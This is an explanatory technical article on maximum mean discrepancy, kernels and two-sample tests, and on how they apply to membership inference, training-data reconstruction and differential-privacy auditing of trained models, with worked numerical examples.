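# Maximum mean discrepancy and its use in analysing privacy attacks on trained models

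## Trained models and the attacks that look for their training data

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two collections of data are. To compute it, one turns each record into a list of numbers, called its features, averages the features within each collection, and takes the distance between the two averages. Statisticians use it mainly to judge whether two samples come from the same source. In recent years, researchers have also used it to study the privacy of machine learning, often by comparing a model's training data with an attacker's guess at those data.

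Organisations that would never publish their customers' or patients' records do publish models trained on them. Wen, Liu and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that look for a model's training data, that these organisations tend to assume the records stay private. Whether the records do stay private depends on how training changes the model.

### Training and stationary points

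A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which the literature writes together as θ. A straight line has two of them, a slope and an intercept; a large language model has billions. Training needs a dataset X of N records, x₁ to x_N, and a loss function l(θ, x), which is large when the model with parameters θ does badly on record x and small when it does well. For a model that predicts a number, the usual loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the true value. The total loss is a sum over the records,

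L(θ, X) = l(θ, x₁) + … + l(θ, x_N),

and training is a search for a θ that makes this sum small. (Many procedures add a penalty on large parameters. It does not depend on the data, so it can wait.)

The search uses the gradient, ∇L(θ, X), a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from θ, computes the gradient again at the new θ, and repeats, usually using a random batch of records at each step. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues describe this process as reaching the minimum "approximately, usually, and without guarantee".

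Where it does reach a minimum, the gradient is zero. Any θ* with ∇L(θ*, X) = 0 is a stationary point. (Minima of a smooth loss are stationary points, but so are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.) Since the total loss is a sum, so is its gradient, and at a stationary point the contributions of the individual records cancel:

∇l(θ*, x₁) + … + ∇l(θ*, x_N) = 0.

This equation matters for privacy because someone who holds θ* and knows the loss function knows everything in it except the records, and can search for records that satisfy it. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, assumes, as earlier work on such attacks did, that the released parameters satisfy the equation exactly. This is an idealisation for large networks, whose owners often stop training well before the gradient reaches zero.

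### Asking about one record, or searching for all of them

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Learning this can be harmful by itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the study also learns the neighbour's diagnosis, even if the data have no column for it.

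The simplest attack works because training lowers the model's loss on the training records. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and answers "member" if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. The attack's performance is measured by its true positive rate, which is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate, which is the share of non-members it labels as members.

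Domingo-Ferrer (2025) is not alarmed by membership attacks, pointing out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that training sets rarely cover a whole population. If an attacker knows only Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds that a record with those values was in the training set, the record may belong to somebody else, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. This is a fair objection to attacks that start from a few common attributes. It is much weaker when the attacker holds data that fits only one person, such as a genome, and according to NIST the first membership attacks were on genomic data.

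In data reconstruction, the attacker has the model but no candidate record, and tries to produce the training data from the model. This is a search problem, whereas membership inference is a yes-or-no decision. In principle, an attacker could reconstruct the data by testing every possible record for membership. Domingo-Ferrer compares this to guessing a cryptographic key, because trying every possibility is infeasible once a record carries 64 bits of information or more. A small photograph carries far more than that. Practical attacks need a better way to guide the search, and the stationary-point equation provides one. In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues used a related equation to reconstruct training data from the parameters of a neural network that sorted inputs into two classes. Later work extended the attack to networks with more classes.

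With language models, an attacker can take a more direct approach and prompt the model until it reproduces a text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered varying amounts of book text from four commercial models this way, despite the models' safeguards. Such results need a control, namely matched texts from outside the training data, because a capable model will repeat almost any passage already in its prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that models did this at essentially the same rate for texts inside and outside the training data. The results are evidence of memorisation only to the extent that models reproduce training texts more often than the matched texts.

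What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can send queries to the model and read its answers. One with white-box access has the architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and classes one who has the model but not the data as "gray-box". Wynne and Wen et al. use the looser sense of "white-box", which suits reconstruction because an attacker who already had the data would have nothing to reconstruct. Wynne's attacker has white-box access in this sense but no samples from the population that the training data came from.

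### Differential privacy and how to audit it

The main formal defence against these attacks is differential privacy; Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) is the standard reference. It is a property of a randomised procedure T that takes in a dataset and gives out something, for instance a trained model. T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

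Pr[T(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that any output of the procedure would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been different or absent. The factor e^ε limits how much the probabilities can change, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0.21 the factor is about 1.23. At ε = 19.61, the value that NIST reports for the 2020 US census release, it is over 300 million, so the inequality alone rules out very little, though the actual leakage may be far smaller than the bound. "Differ in one record" can mean either that one dataset has an extra record or that both have the same size and one record is swapped. The size of the dataset is private under the first reading and public under the second.

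Differential privacy covers only the harm that comes from taking part in a study. Dwork (2011) explains this with a parable about Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would go up whether or not her data were in the study, so differential privacy does not prevent this. It should not, because the finding is the reason for doing the study.

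To train a model under the guarantee, developers usually shorten each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length and add random noise to the sum before each step. The proof that this works is sound, but code can fail to match the proof, and so there is a third activity beside the two attacks. Privacy auditing tests from a procedure's outputs whether the claimed ε and δ can be true. The link to membership inference is short. Take S to be the set of models on which an attack answers "member". Then the left side of the inequality is the attack's true positive rate, the probability on the right is its false positive rate, and

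true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

An attack that beats this bound refutes the claim.

In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues tested a training method that was claimed to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They took one more digit, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard in its corner. They then trained 100,000 models on MNIST alone and 100,000 on MNIST plus the altered image. The loss on that image fell below 2.64 for 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others. Under the claimed guarantee, a false positive rate of 0.174% allows a true positive rate of about 0.22%, but the attack reached 4.9%. Even with a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The cause was a bug in the code that made the noise too small by a factor of the batch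 size, 4,096.

Such errors still occur. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries by inspecting the code as it ran, and found 13 violations. In one library, a function cleaned the data to limit the influence of outliers but then computed its result from the original data. Cebere and colleagues note that a clean audit proves nothing beyond the datasets and code paths it tested.

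### Datasets as sums of point masses

To say how close an attacker has come to a training set, one needs to treat a dataset as a single mathematical object. The usual device is the empirical measure. Let δ(x) stand for a point mass at x, a unit of weight sitting at that one location (it has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy). The training set becomes

P = δ(x₁) + … + δ(x_N).

The dataset {2, 2, 5}, for example, becomes a weight of two at 2 and a weight of one at 5. The order of the records is lost, repeated records add their weights, and the total weight is N, the number of records. Most textbooks divide by N so that the total is one, but Wynne keeps the total at N because an attacker may want to learn the number of records.

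The attacker's guess takes the same form, with M candidate points z₁ to z_M and a weight for each:

Q = w₁δ(z₁) + … + w_Mδ(z_M).

The candidates have weights because the attacker must choose M without knowing N. With 50 unweighted candidates and 434 real records, P and Q would differ greatly in total weight however good the candidates were. Adjustable weights remove that mismatch. The attack succeeds completely when Q = P, which means that the attacker's weights at each location add up to the number of training records there.

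An attack usually will not recover the training data completely, but an attacker may be content with less. Wynne gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. An attack on it might produce pictures of cats and dogs, none of which was in the training set, but the attacker would still learn what sort of data the model was trained on. This does little harm when the data are pictures of pets, and Domingo-Ferrer argues that facts about a dataset as a whole seldom expose anyone in it. He allows an exception where all the records concern one person, such as the health measurements on a single phone. A model's owner may also have commercial reasons to keep the general character of the data secret.

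If an attack can count as successful when its result is only approximately right, the attacker has to choose a distance between P and Q. MMD is one such distance. It compares the average features of P and Q, so the choice of features determines which differences affect its value.

### Two training sets, one line

Even unlimited effort may not bring Q to P, and Wynne has a very small example of why. Fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b to the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1) by least squares. The total loss is

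b² + (a + b − 1)²,

which is zero at a = 1, b = 0 and nowhere else, so the trained model is f(x) = x. Now fit a line to (1, 1) and (2, 2) instead. The loss is

(a + b − 1)² + (2a + b − 2)²,

and this too is zero only at a = 1, b = 0. The owner of either dataset releases the same two numbers. No attack on the release can tell which dataset was behind it, whatever the attacker's computing power, because there is no difference in the release to find.

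Many other datasets give the same line. Any set of points on it will do, provided that they have at least two different inputs. So will the four points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), none of which is on the line. To see what they have in common, write each record as an input sₙ and an output yₙ and set the gradient of the loss to zero at a = 1, b = 0. There are two parameters, so there are two equations:

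Σ (sₙ − yₙ) = 0 and Σ sₙ(sₙ − yₙ) = 0.

Every training set that satisfies both conditions and has at least two different inputs produces f(x) = x, and no other training set does. The released line determines these two sums but not the rest of the data, such as the number of records or the range of the inputs. An attacker who already knows that the inputs were 0 and 1 can infer more, but that knowledge did not come from the model. The argument also requires training to have reached the exact minimum. If the owner stopped gradient descent early, the two datasets would generally produce slightly different slopes and intercepts, and the difference would give information about which dataset was used.

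Domingo-Ferrer notes that database researchers know the same effect, since a set of published statistics may be compatible with many different databases. Wynne complains that people working on trained models have tended to treat a failed reconstruction as a weakness of the attack, when it may be a property of the model. Each parameter gives the attacker one equation, so a line gives two and a neural network with a million parameters gives a million, some of which may repeat one another. The more independent equations there are, the fewer training sets can satisfy them all. The question for a released model is therefore which properties of its training data it fixes, and whether those leave only one possible training set.

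## Definition and estimation of maximum mean discrepancy

The line in the last example determined two sums of numbers computed from its training records. MMD compares datasets by averaging such numbers. Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues (2006) introduced the measure in *Integrating Structured Biological data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy* to test whether two sets of biological data came from the same distribution. The standard account is *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012).

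### Features and kernels

A feature map φ is a rule that turns a record x into a vector φ(x). As a running example, suppose the records are single numbers and φ(x) = (x, x²), so the record 2 becomes (2, 4).

The feature vectors belong to a Hilbert space H, which has an inner product. For vectors with finitely many entries, the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It defines lengths, ‖u‖ = √⟨u, u⟩, and distances, ‖u − v‖. A Hilbert space may also contain vectors with infinitely many entries, as long as the squares of each vector's entries have a finite sum. The formal definition also requires that any sequence of vectors that become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

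The kernel k is the inner product of two records' feature vectors,

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩,

and one can read it as a score of how similar the records are. In the running example it is xx′ + x²x′².

A kernel often has a short formula even when its feature vectors are long. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the subject, gives the example of the map that sends a record (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). The kernel for this map is the square of the ordinary inner product of two records. Using the formula saves little computation with three features, but it saves almost all of it when the features are all the products of five entries from a record of a thousand.

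The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ sets how near two records must be to count as similar. Its feature vectors are infinitely long. When the records are single numbers, the entries of φ(x) are exp(−x²/2σ²) · xʲ / (σʲ√j!) for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying matching entries for x and x′ and adding them up gives the power series of exp(xx′/σ²) times two factors that depend on one record each, and the product is the Gaussian kernel. Nobody ever writes these vectors out, because the formula for k makes them unnecessary.

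A function k of two records is a kernel only if it is symmetric and the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is non-negative for any records x₁ to x_n and any numbers c₁ to c_n. The sum cannot be negative because it equals the squared length of c₁φ(x₁) + … + c_nφ(x_n), where φ is the kernel's feature map. Aronszajn proved in 1950 that these conditions are also sufficient. Any similarity score that meets them, whether it compares text, graphs or numbers, therefore has a feature map, even if the map is unknown.

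Each vector f in H also defines a function on records, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. In the running example the vector (a, b) defines the function ax + bx². The collection of these functions is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k, so named because taking the inner product of f with φ(x) reproduces the value of f at x. The length ‖f‖ limits how large and how steep the function can be:

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(x, x) and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

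Both follow from the fact that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths.

### The distance between mean embeddings

The mean embedding of a distribution P is its average feature vector, μ_P = E_P[φ(x)], where E_P stands for the average over records drawn from P. MMD is the distance between two of them:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

If each record x has features (x, x²), the records in the sample {0, 2} have features (0, 0) and (2, 4), which average to (1, 2). Both records in the sample {1, 1} have features (1, 1). The difference between the two averages is (0, 1), which has length 1, so the MMD is 1. The samples have the same mean, so the MMD comes entirely from the difference in their average squares.

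The average always exists for a finite dataset, but it may not exist for a distribution with very heavy tails. For example, the Cauchy distribution has no mean, so it has no mean embedding under (x, x²). Gretton and colleagues prove that μ_P exists if the average of √k(x, x), which is the average length of a feature vector, is finite. A bounded kernel guarantees this for every distribution, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) cites the converse, that every distribution has an embedding only if the kernel is bounded. The Gaussian kernel is bounded, since k(x, x) = 1 for every record.

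To compute the distance without feature vectors, expand the square:

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

An inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, so ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ is the average of k(x, x′) over two independent draws x and x′ from P. Treating the other terms in the same way gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y),

with x and x′ from P and y and y′ from Q. (Here y is a record, not the output of a model.) The squared distance is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them.

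In the running example, the four ordered pairs from {0, 2} have kernel values 0, 0, 0 and 20, with average 5. Every pair from {1, 1} has the value 2. Across the samples, k(0, 1) = 0 and k(2, 1) = 6, with average 3. The total is 5 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 1, as before.

The same algebra covers the unscaled, weighted measures of the previous section. The embeddings are then sums, φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_N) for the training set and w₁φ(z₁) + … + w_Mφ(z_M) for the candidates, and the squared distance is

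Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ wᵢwⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) − 2Σ wⱼk(xᵢ, zⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. A single candidate at 1 with weight 2 has exactly the embedding of the dataset {1, 1}. The rest of this section keeps to distributions and samples with total weight one.

### The largest difference in means

The name of the measure comes from a different formula. Pick a function f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space with length at most one, average it over P and over Q, and subtract. MMD is the largest difference that any such f can achieve:

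MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of ( E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(y)] ).

This is the same quantity. The average of f over P is the average of ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, which is ⟨f, μ_P⟩, so the difference in means is ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among vectors f of length at most one, this inner product is largest when f is the unit vector in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, and its value is then ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

In the running example, the function ax + bx² has mean a + 2b on {0, 2} and a + b on {1, 1}, so the difference is b. Since a² + b² can be at most 1, the maximum difference is 1, reached by the function x² (a = 0, b = 1). Without this limit there would be no maximum, because b could be arbitrarily large.

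Gretton and colleagues call the function that attains the maximum the witness function. Up to a scale factor, its value at a point t is

E k(x, t) − E k(y, t),

the average similarity of t to P minus its average similarity to Q. With a Gaussian kernel it is the difference between two smoothed histograms. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and equal variances, using 20,000 samples. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The witness function came out negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. It thus locates a difference that the MMD reduces to one number. If P is a training set and Q an attacker's guess, the function is positive where the attacker has placed too little weight.

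### Estimates from samples

In most applications P and Q are unknown, and one has a sample x₁ to x_n from P and another, y₁ to y_m, from Q. The obvious estimate puts sample averages into the kernel form:

(1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

This is the squared distance between the samples' mean features, so it cannot be negative. On average, it overestimates the squared distance between the distributions, because the first two sums include pairs with i = j, which compare a record with itself, whereas the kernel form uses two independent draws.

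The unbiased estimate leaves out the pairs that match a record with itself, and so divides by n(n − 1) and m(m − 1). Its expected value is exactly the squared MMD, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives it as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. The estimate can be negative, even though it estimates a squared distance. For {0, 2} and {1, 1} it is 0 + 2 − 6 = −4, but estimates from only two records per sample are very imprecise.

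Which of the two formulas to use depends on the question. Someone comparing an attacker's candidates with the actual training records has both datasets in full, so the "biased" formula gives the exact distance between them. It is biased only as an estimate of the distance between the populations the datasets were drawn from.

Both estimates need a kernel value for every pair of records, so the cost grows with the square of the number of records. Two samples of 10,000 take about 200 million evaluations, and two samples of a million take about two trillion. Where the feature vectors are short, as in the running example, one can avoid this by averaging them directly. Otherwise there are several cheaper approximations:

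- Gretton and colleagues split the data into small groups of two records from each sample, compute an unbiased estimate from each group, and average the results. The cost is proportional to the number of records and almost nothing has to stay in memory, but the estimate is much noisier.
- Zaremba and colleagues, in *B-tests* (2013), use larger blocks. Even moderate block sizes made the resulting test far more likely to notice a real difference than the version with the smallest groups.
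- Random features, which Muandet and colleagues describe, replace an infinitely long feature vector with a short random one whose inner products come close to the kernel.
- A recent test, *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), uses the Nyström method, which approximates the full table of kernel values from a subset of the records.

The error of the full estimate shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove that if all kernel values lie between 0 and K, the biased estimate of the MMD (not squared) is within

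2√(K/n) + 2√(K/m) + ε

of the true value, except with probability at most 2exp(−ε²nm / 2K(n + m)). With K = 1 and 1,000 records in each sample, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.25, on a scale where the largest possible MMD is √2. With 100,000 records in each it is about 0.025. These are worst-case margins and typical errors are a good deal smaller.

The number of entries in a record, its dimension, does not appear in the bound, which is one reason MMD is popular for images and other large records. Muandet and colleagues warn that the dimension can still enter through the constants, and several studies have found that tests based on MMD lose power as the dimension grows. Even a small estimation error can make two distributions hard to tell apart if the true MMD between them is smaller than the error.

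### The noise floor

Two samples from the same distribution will almost never have identical mean features, so the biased estimate is almost always positive even when the true discrepancy is zero. To calculate its average size in this case, let both samples have n records, let k(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian kernel, and let κ be the average kernel value between two independent draws.

Within one sample there are n² ordered pairs. Of these, n compare a record with itself and have the value 1, and the others have the value κ on average. The expected average within each sample is therefore 1/n + (1 − 1/n)κ. Every pair across the samples consists of independent draws, with average κ. Putting the three terms together,

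2/n + 2(1 − 1/n)κ − 2κ = 2(1 − κ)/n.

With κ = 0.5 and n = 100, the expected squared MMD is 0.01, or an MMD of about 0.1. Reducing the MMD to about 0.01 requires 10,000 records in each sample. By the same argument, the expected squared MMD for samples of different sizes n and m is (1 − κ)(1/n + 1/m).

This floor is a useful reference point for privacy. If an attacker's candidates have a squared MMD of 2(1 − κ)/n from a training set of the same size, they are no closer to it than a fresh sample from the same population would be on average. A value far below the floor needs an explanation other than good general knowledge of the population.

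When the two distributions are equal, the unbiased estimate averages zero, and its fluctuations around zero shrink like 1/n. Gretton and colleagues derived the limiting distribution of these fluctuations, an infinite weighted sum whose weights depend on both the kernel and the unknown distribution P. No universal table can therefore give the value above which an estimate is too large to be chance.

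### The permutation test

A two-sample test decides whether two samples come from the same distribution. The permutation test finds its threshold by reshuffling the data, in these steps:

1. Compute the squared MMD between the two samples.
2. Pool all n + m records, shuffle them, and deal n into one group and m into the other.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
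5. Count the shuffles whose value is at least as large as the original one. Add one to the count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.
6. Conclude that the distributions differ if the p-value is at most a level chosen beforehand, such as 0.05.

If the samples come from the same distribution, the original split is just another random split of the pooled records, so the probability that its MMD estimate ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%, for any sample size. The shuffles take little computation because the kernel values do not change and can be computed once, then summed in different groupings.

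The four numbers in {0, 2} and {1, 1} can be split into a first and a second sample of two in six ways. Two of these splits keep 0 and 2 together, as in the observed samples, and have a squared MMD of 1. The other four separate them, giving mean features of (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 2.5) and a squared MMD of 5. The observed value is the smallest these numbers can produce, so the p-value is 1 and the nonzero distance is not evidence that the samples come from different distributions.

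Gretton and colleagues use a bound like the one above to derive a threshold that needs no shuffling and is valid for every distribution. With n records in each sample, the test rejects equality at the 5% level if the MMD exceeds about 3.45 × √(2K/n). This test has low sensitivity. They compared it with a close relative of the permutation test, which resamples the pooled records, on gene-expression data from two subtypes of cancer, with 25 records per sample and 2,118 measurements per record. At that sample size the universal threshold is about 0.98 out of a possible 1.41, and the test never found the difference in 1,000 repetitions. The resampling test found it every time, and raised a false alarm in 0.9% of the repetitions when both samples came from the same subtype.

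A test that finds no difference between two distributions does not establish that they are the same. Gretton and colleagues give an example. Suppose we draw m² records from P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those records at random. P and Q may be very different, since Q produces only records from a fixed list. But m draws from Q are all distinct with probability above 0.6, and when they are, they have the same distribution as m fresh draws from P. No test can therefore reliably tell P and Q apart from samples of size m.

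### Other distances between distributions

Several older distances are, like MMD, defined as a largest difference in means, and differ only in the functions they allow. Total variation allows every function with values between −1 and 1, though many texts halve the result. The Wasserstein distance allows functions whose slope never exceeds one. It also equals the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to rearrange P into Q, so computer scientists call it the earth mover's distance.

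The simplest case shows how differently these behave. Let P be a point mass at 0 and Q a point mass some way off on the line:

| Distance | Allowed functions | Q at 0.1 | Q at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | values between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wasserstein | slope at most 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | length at most 1 in H | 0.1 | 1.41 |

Total variation between two point masses is at its maximum whenever the points differ. An attacker who recovered every training photograph with one pixel slightly wrong in each would therefore score no better than one who submitted random noise. MMD with a Gaussian kernel behaves like the Wasserstein distance when the points are close together, and levels off once they are far apart compared with the bandwidth.

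The limits on f(x) from the start of the section relate MMD to total variation and Wasserstein distance. If k(x, x) is at most C, a function of length one has values between −√C and √C, so MMD is at most √C times the total variation. The function's slope is also at most one when the distance between two records is the distance between their feature vectors, so MMD is at most the Wasserstein distance based on that distance. Distributions that are close in total variation or in this Wasserstein distance are therefore close in MMD, but the converse can fail.

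MMD is also easier to estimate than total variation or the Wasserstein distance. Two samples from a continuous distribution almost never share a record, so the total variation between them is 2 however many records they contain. The Wasserstein distance between samples does converge, but Muandet and colleagues note that it converges more slowly as the dimension of the records increases. Computing it also requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas MMD requires only averages.

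The energy distance, which statisticians developed separately, is

2E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|.

The energy distance looks like the kernel form of MMD with the signs reversed, because a distance is large where a similarity is small. If we substitute the kernel k(x, x′) = (|x| + |x′| − |x − x′|)/2 into that form, the terms in |x| and |y| cancel, leaving half the energy distance. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) credits Sejdinovic and colleagues with the proof that distances of this type are zero only when the two distributions are equal. The energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, but its kernel is unbounded, and the formula is defined only for distributions with finite means.

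## What the feature map and the Hilbert space make visible

MMD compares averages of features, so it misses any difference that leaves those averages unchanged. For example, the samples {0, 2} and {1, 1} both average to 1, so their MMD is 0 under the single feature φ(x) = x. Under the features (x, x²), their MMD is 1, because x² averages to 2 in the first sample and 1 in the second.

Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, worked out what some simple kernels measure. A constant kernel gives an MMD of zero between any two distributions. The ordinary inner product of two records, which corresponds to φ(x) = x, gives the distance between the means. For single numbers, the kernel (1 + xx′)² has the features (1, √2·x, x²), so

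MMD² = 2 × (difference in means)² + (difference in average squares)².

When records have several entries, this kernel's features also include the product of every pair of entries, so the kernel compares only means and covariances (how strongly pairs of entries vary together). Statisticians call the averages of x, x², x³ and so on the moments of a distribution, and a polynomial kernel of degree p compares the moments up to order p.

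Matching moments can be a very weak form of success for an attacker. Suppose the training set is 500 photographs of faces and the features are the raw pixel values. An attacker who submits one candidate, the average of the 500 photographs, with weight 500, has an MMD of exactly zero, even though that average is a blur that looks like none of the faces.

### No finite list of features is enough

Adding more moments to the features still leaves some different samples with an MMD of zero. The samples {1, 1, 1, 3} and {0, 2, 2, 2} both have mean 1.5 and average square 3, so their MMD under (x, x²) is zero. Their average cubes are 7.5 and 6, so adding x³ to the features separates them, but other pairs of different samples match on all three averages.

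The same thing happens with any feature map that has a finite number d of entries, whatever those entries are. Take d + 2 different records and look for weights a₁ to a_{d+2} that add up to zero and also satisfy

a₁φ(x₁) + … + a_{d+2}φ(x_{d+2}) = 0.

These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution. Since the weights add up to zero, some are positive and some negative. The records with positive weights form P, and those with negative weights, with the signs reversed, form Q. Both have the same total weight, so dividing by it turns them into probability distributions. P and Q have no record in common, yet they have the same average features. This construction gives the two samples above when the records are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the weights are −1, 3, −3 and 1.

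A finite feature map can still be enough to distinguish small datasets. The d features 1, x, x² and so on up to x^{d−1} separate any two different weighted collections of numbers that have at most d distinct values between them. For each of these values, some polynomial of degree at most d − 1 equals 1 there and 0 at the others, so its weighted sum over a collection is the weight at that value. The weighted sums of the features determine this sum, and therefore every weight. The number of features relative to the number of records matters when the features are a model's gradients, which have one entry per parameter.

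### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Muandet and colleagues describe this as losing no information when a distribution is replaced by its mean embedding. By the argument above, a characteristic kernel on numbers or images needs infinitely many features. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many, and Fourier analysis shows that it is characteristic.

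Pick a frequency ω and give each record x the two features cos ωx and sin ωx. The inner product for two records is

cos ωx · cos ωx′ + sin ωx · sin ωx′ = cos ω(x − x′).

Now draw ω at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. The average of cos ω(x − x′) over these draws is exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), which is the Gaussian kernel. Its squared MMD is therefore the average, over the same draws, of

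D(ω) = (E_P[cos ωx] − E_Q[cos ωy])² + (E_P[sin ωx] − E_Q[sin ωy])².

D(ω) is never negative and changes continuously with ω, and the normal density is positive at every frequency, so the average can be zero only if D(ω) is zero everywhere. In that case, cos ωx and sin ωx have the same averages under P and Q at every frequency. By a standard theorem of probability, these averages determine a distribution, so P = Q.

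For {0, 2} and {1, 1}, the formula simplifies to D(ω) = (1 − cos ω)². This is positive except when ω is a multiple of 2π, where the wave repeats at every whole number and so has the same value at 0, 1 and 2.

Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues turned this argument into an exact criterion for bounded, continuous kernels that depend only on x − x′. Each such kernel distributes weight over frequencies, and it is characteristic if and only if every range of frequencies has some weight. The sinc kernel, sin(σ(x − x′))/(x − x′), fails because it puts no weight on frequencies above σ. When they added a fast ripple to the density of a Cauchy distribution, the MMD between the original and the altered distribution was exactly zero, even though the two distributions differ.

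### Weighted records and signed measures

A characteristic kernel's guarantee covers only probability distributions, but the training set P has total weight N and the attacker's Q may have a different total. Their difference P − Q is a signed measure, with positive weights at the training records and negative weights at the candidates. A zero MMD implies full recovery only if all weights cancel in every signed measure with a zero embedding.

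The kernel k(x, y) = |x| + |y| − |x − y| shows that this is a stronger requirement. It is twice the kernel behind the energy distance, so it separates any two different probability distributions with finite means. But for every y,

k(0, y) = |0| + |y| − |0 − y| = 0.

In particular, k(0, 0) = 0, so the feature vector of the record 0 has length zero. The training set {0, 5} has the embedding φ(0) + φ(5) = φ(5), which is also the embedding of {5} and of {0, 0, 0, 5}. An attacker who submits the single candidate 5 with weight 1 therefore reaches an MMD of zero but misses the record 0. Zero is a common value in many datasets.

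Dividing each dataset by its size removes the problem. The average feature vector of {0, 5} is then φ(5)/2, while that of {5} is still φ(5), and the squared MMD between them is 2.5. When the total weights are equal, any weight missing at 0 must appear at another point, where it has an effect. For the same reason, a characteristic kernel would be enough for an attacker who knew N and constrained the weights to sum to N.

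Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf (2016), in *Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, show how to construct characteristic kernels that do not separate all signed measures. The construction takes a kernel that does, such as the Gaussian, and replaces every feature vector φ(x) by φ(x) − φ(z) for a chosen record z. This leaves the MMD between probability distributions unchanged, because φ(z) cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but it makes the feature vector of z zero. They also prove conversely that every characteristic kernel that fails to separate all signed measures arises in this way, though a weighted collection of records may take the place of z.

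A characteristic kernel can therefore miss at most one pattern of weights, together with its multiples. If it missed two patterns that were not multiples of each other, some combination of them would have total weight zero and a zero embedding, which is impossible for a characteristic kernel. Adding a positive constant to the kernel fixes this. Adding 1 gives every record an extra feature equal to 1, whose sum over a dataset is the total weight, so the squared MMD grows by (N − w₁ − … − w_M)². In the example, {0, 5} and {5} are now at distance 1.

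For finite datasets, the exact requirement is that the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) from the definition of a kernel, taken over distinct records, is zero only when every c is zero. A kernel with this property is strictly positive definite.

Universal kernels have it. A kernel is universal if its functions can come as close as one likes to every continuous function on a compact set, which for numbers or images means a closed and bounded one, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose weights a₁ to a_r at distinct records have a zero embedding. Then for every function f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space,

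a₁f(x₁) + … + a_rf(x_r) = ⟨f, a₁φ(x₁) + … + a_rφ(x_r)⟩ = 0.

Some continuous function equals 1 at x₁ and 0 at the other records. Because the kernel is universal, the Hilbert space contains a function f within η of it, for any η > 0. It follows that |a₁| ≤ η(|a₁| + … + |a_r|) for every η > 0, so a₁ = 0. The same argument shows that the other weights are 0.

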